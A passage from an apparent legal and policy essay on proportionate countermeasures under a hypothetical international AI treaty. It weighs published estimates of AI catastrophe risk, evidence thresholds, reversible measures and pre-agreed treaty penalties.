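A cannot get the number it needs from published estimates. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 per cent. They cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. In 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio spoke of a 20 per cent chance that AI "turns out catastrophic".

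In a survey from the same year, 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, assuming somebody builds AI that can outperform people at every task. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) is far more pessimistic. It calls catastrophe "the most likely outcome" if anyone builds a superhuman system with present methods, which suggests a probability of more than half.

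Other recent warnings include no figure for the risk. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and one of the three people who proposed MAIM, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people. VOA reports that he urged researchers to depart from their "default path". A government could cite his warning as evidence of concern, but could not use it in a calculation.

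Risk estimates in use in 2025 and 2026 run from below 10 per cent to above 50 per cent, and some were already two or three years old. For 8 billion people, 10 per cent means 800 million expected deaths and 50 per cent means 4 billion. The estimates also cover different outcomes, since one person may mean extinction and another a terrible disaster that most people survive. Several apply only if somebody has already built a superhuman system.

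None of them measures the danger from one training run at five times an agreed limit. Someone could believe that AI has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe this century but only a one in a million chance of doing so through B's present system. If A used the 20 per cent figure, it would hold B responsible for the danger from every future system in the world, including A's own.

If many of the people who build these systems think a catastrophe is a real possibility, A can reasonably take an AI treaty more seriously than an agreement on airline routes, even though their estimates vary widely. Their views are much better evidence for the gravity of the breach than for any particular figure for its expected harm.

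### The case for counting extreme risks anyway

Refusing to count the catastrophe at all can also produce an absurd result. Suppose B's own engineers found that the system had a one in ten chance of escaping their control and killing millions of people, and B decided to run it anyway. If A could count only the cost of its idle inspectors, its response would be limited to trade measures worth 10 million dollars a month.

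Scher and colleagues make the point more broadly. They note that governments impose strict precautions, in the nuclear industry and elsewhere, against dangers that are hundreds of times less likely than a 10 per cent chance of extinction and would kill millions of times fewer people. They argue that it would be strange to accept a much larger danger from AI.

The comparison is a strong argument for regulating AI and negotiating a treaty, but a weaker one about countermeasures. A nuclear regulator makes a company under its authority pay for precautions, after an investigation and usually with a right of appeal. State A would be judging its own case and damaging another State's property. Even someone who thinks a 10 per cent chance of extinction is intolerable could want somebody other than State A to check that estimate.

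But this reply doesn't answer the example of B's engineers, because there the evidence comes from B. A sensible rule should let A respond more heavily when the danger is well established than when it is a guess, but it is difficult to allow this without also letting A use a guess to justify a heavier response.

A threshold of evidence would help. The danger would count only if A could point to evidence that did not depend on its own judgment, such as inspectors' findings, repeated tests of the system, or B's internal documents. "Plausible indications", the standard in the climate opinion, might be enough for a modest and reversible response. A should need clear and convincing evidence of a specific danger for any response that would do lasting damage. This would exclude the one in 100 million chance and include the engineers' report.

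In the example, A would probably fail the stricter test. It can prove the size of B's training run from outside, but not what the system can do, because B has kept the inspectors out. B would therefore benefit from its own obstruction. A could fairly put heavier pressure on B to allow access, since the refusal is proven. But it still could not justify destroying the model, which seems right when nobody outside B knows whether the model is dangerous.

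Once A has shown that the danger is real, it still has to decide how heavy its response may be. The threshold does not settle this, and the evidence will rarely yield a precise probability. At most, a judge could then weigh facts rather than simply accept a number.

Requiring A to try reversible measures first would address a different part of the problem, the harm done if A is wrong. If A suspends trade commitments and later learns that B's system was harmless, it can restore them and pay compensation, whereas destroying the system would be harder to repair. In the example, A could begin with modest trade measures, increase them if B continued to refuse, and consider the interruption only if there was good evidence that two weeks would matter.

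Reversible measures can still be excessive. A tariff is easy to lift, but it can ruin an industry in the meantime. Nine temporary interruptions of two weeks each would cost B 630 million dollars, more than the loss of the model. A court would have to assess the total as well as each step. If the danger really was only days away, going through the steps in order could use up the time that remained. A would then need a plea of necessity, which has much stricter conditions, more than a looser reading of Article 51.

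MIRI notes in its critique of MAIM that deep uncertainty may make governments cautious or may encourage them to assume the worst and act first. If A starts with reversible measures, B at least has time to answer the accusation before A, assuming the worst, does something irreversible.

### Agreeing on the response in advance

The parties could avoid much of this by writing the responses into the treaty. For instance, a State that refused inspectors for 30 days might lose its imports of AI chips until it admitted them. A State that exceeded the training limit might have to place the model under joint control and pay for the inspection. Article 55 of the Articles on State Responsibility allows States to replace the general rules with special ones, though these could not authorise anything that a peremptory norm forbids.

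Such a clause would still reflect a view of how dangerous AI is, but the parties would form that view together, before any of them knew whether it would be the injured State or the responsible one. A government that could end up in either position has reason to reject both the destruction of every model above the limit, which would be too harsh if it were in B's position, and a mere letter of protest, which would be too weak if it were in A's. After a breach, the parties would argue about whether B had exceeded the limit and for how long, which inspectors can establish far more easily than the probability of extinction.

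MIRI favours limits that apply early and that outsiders can monitor, such as limits on making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. Fixed responses would suit these limits well, because a State could detect a breach and correct it before anyone had trained a dangerous system. The early responses would have to be mild, because if the first unregistered chips led to the heaviest penalty, the parties would have no stronger one left to discourage a larger breach.

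The main text of the MIRI proposal names kinds of enforcement but does not specify how severe they should be. It says that States could escalate beyond sanctions "depending on the nature of the developments", so A and B would have much the same dispute as they do under Article 51. The proposal would also put the United States and China in charge of the agreement at first, and neither is likely to approve a severe response to its own breach. A fixed scale that applied automatically would be fairer to smaller States, although a powerful State might refuse to sign it.

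A treaty's scale of responses would not bind a State that stayed outside the treaty. Scher and colleagues want the coalition to suppress dangerous AI development everywhere, and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that members should be willing to destroy a data centre outside the agreement by airstrike. An airstrike can never be a lawful countermeasure, and a State outside the treaty would not have breached a limit it had never accepted. The coalition could still refuse to sell that State chips, or offer it benefits for joining.
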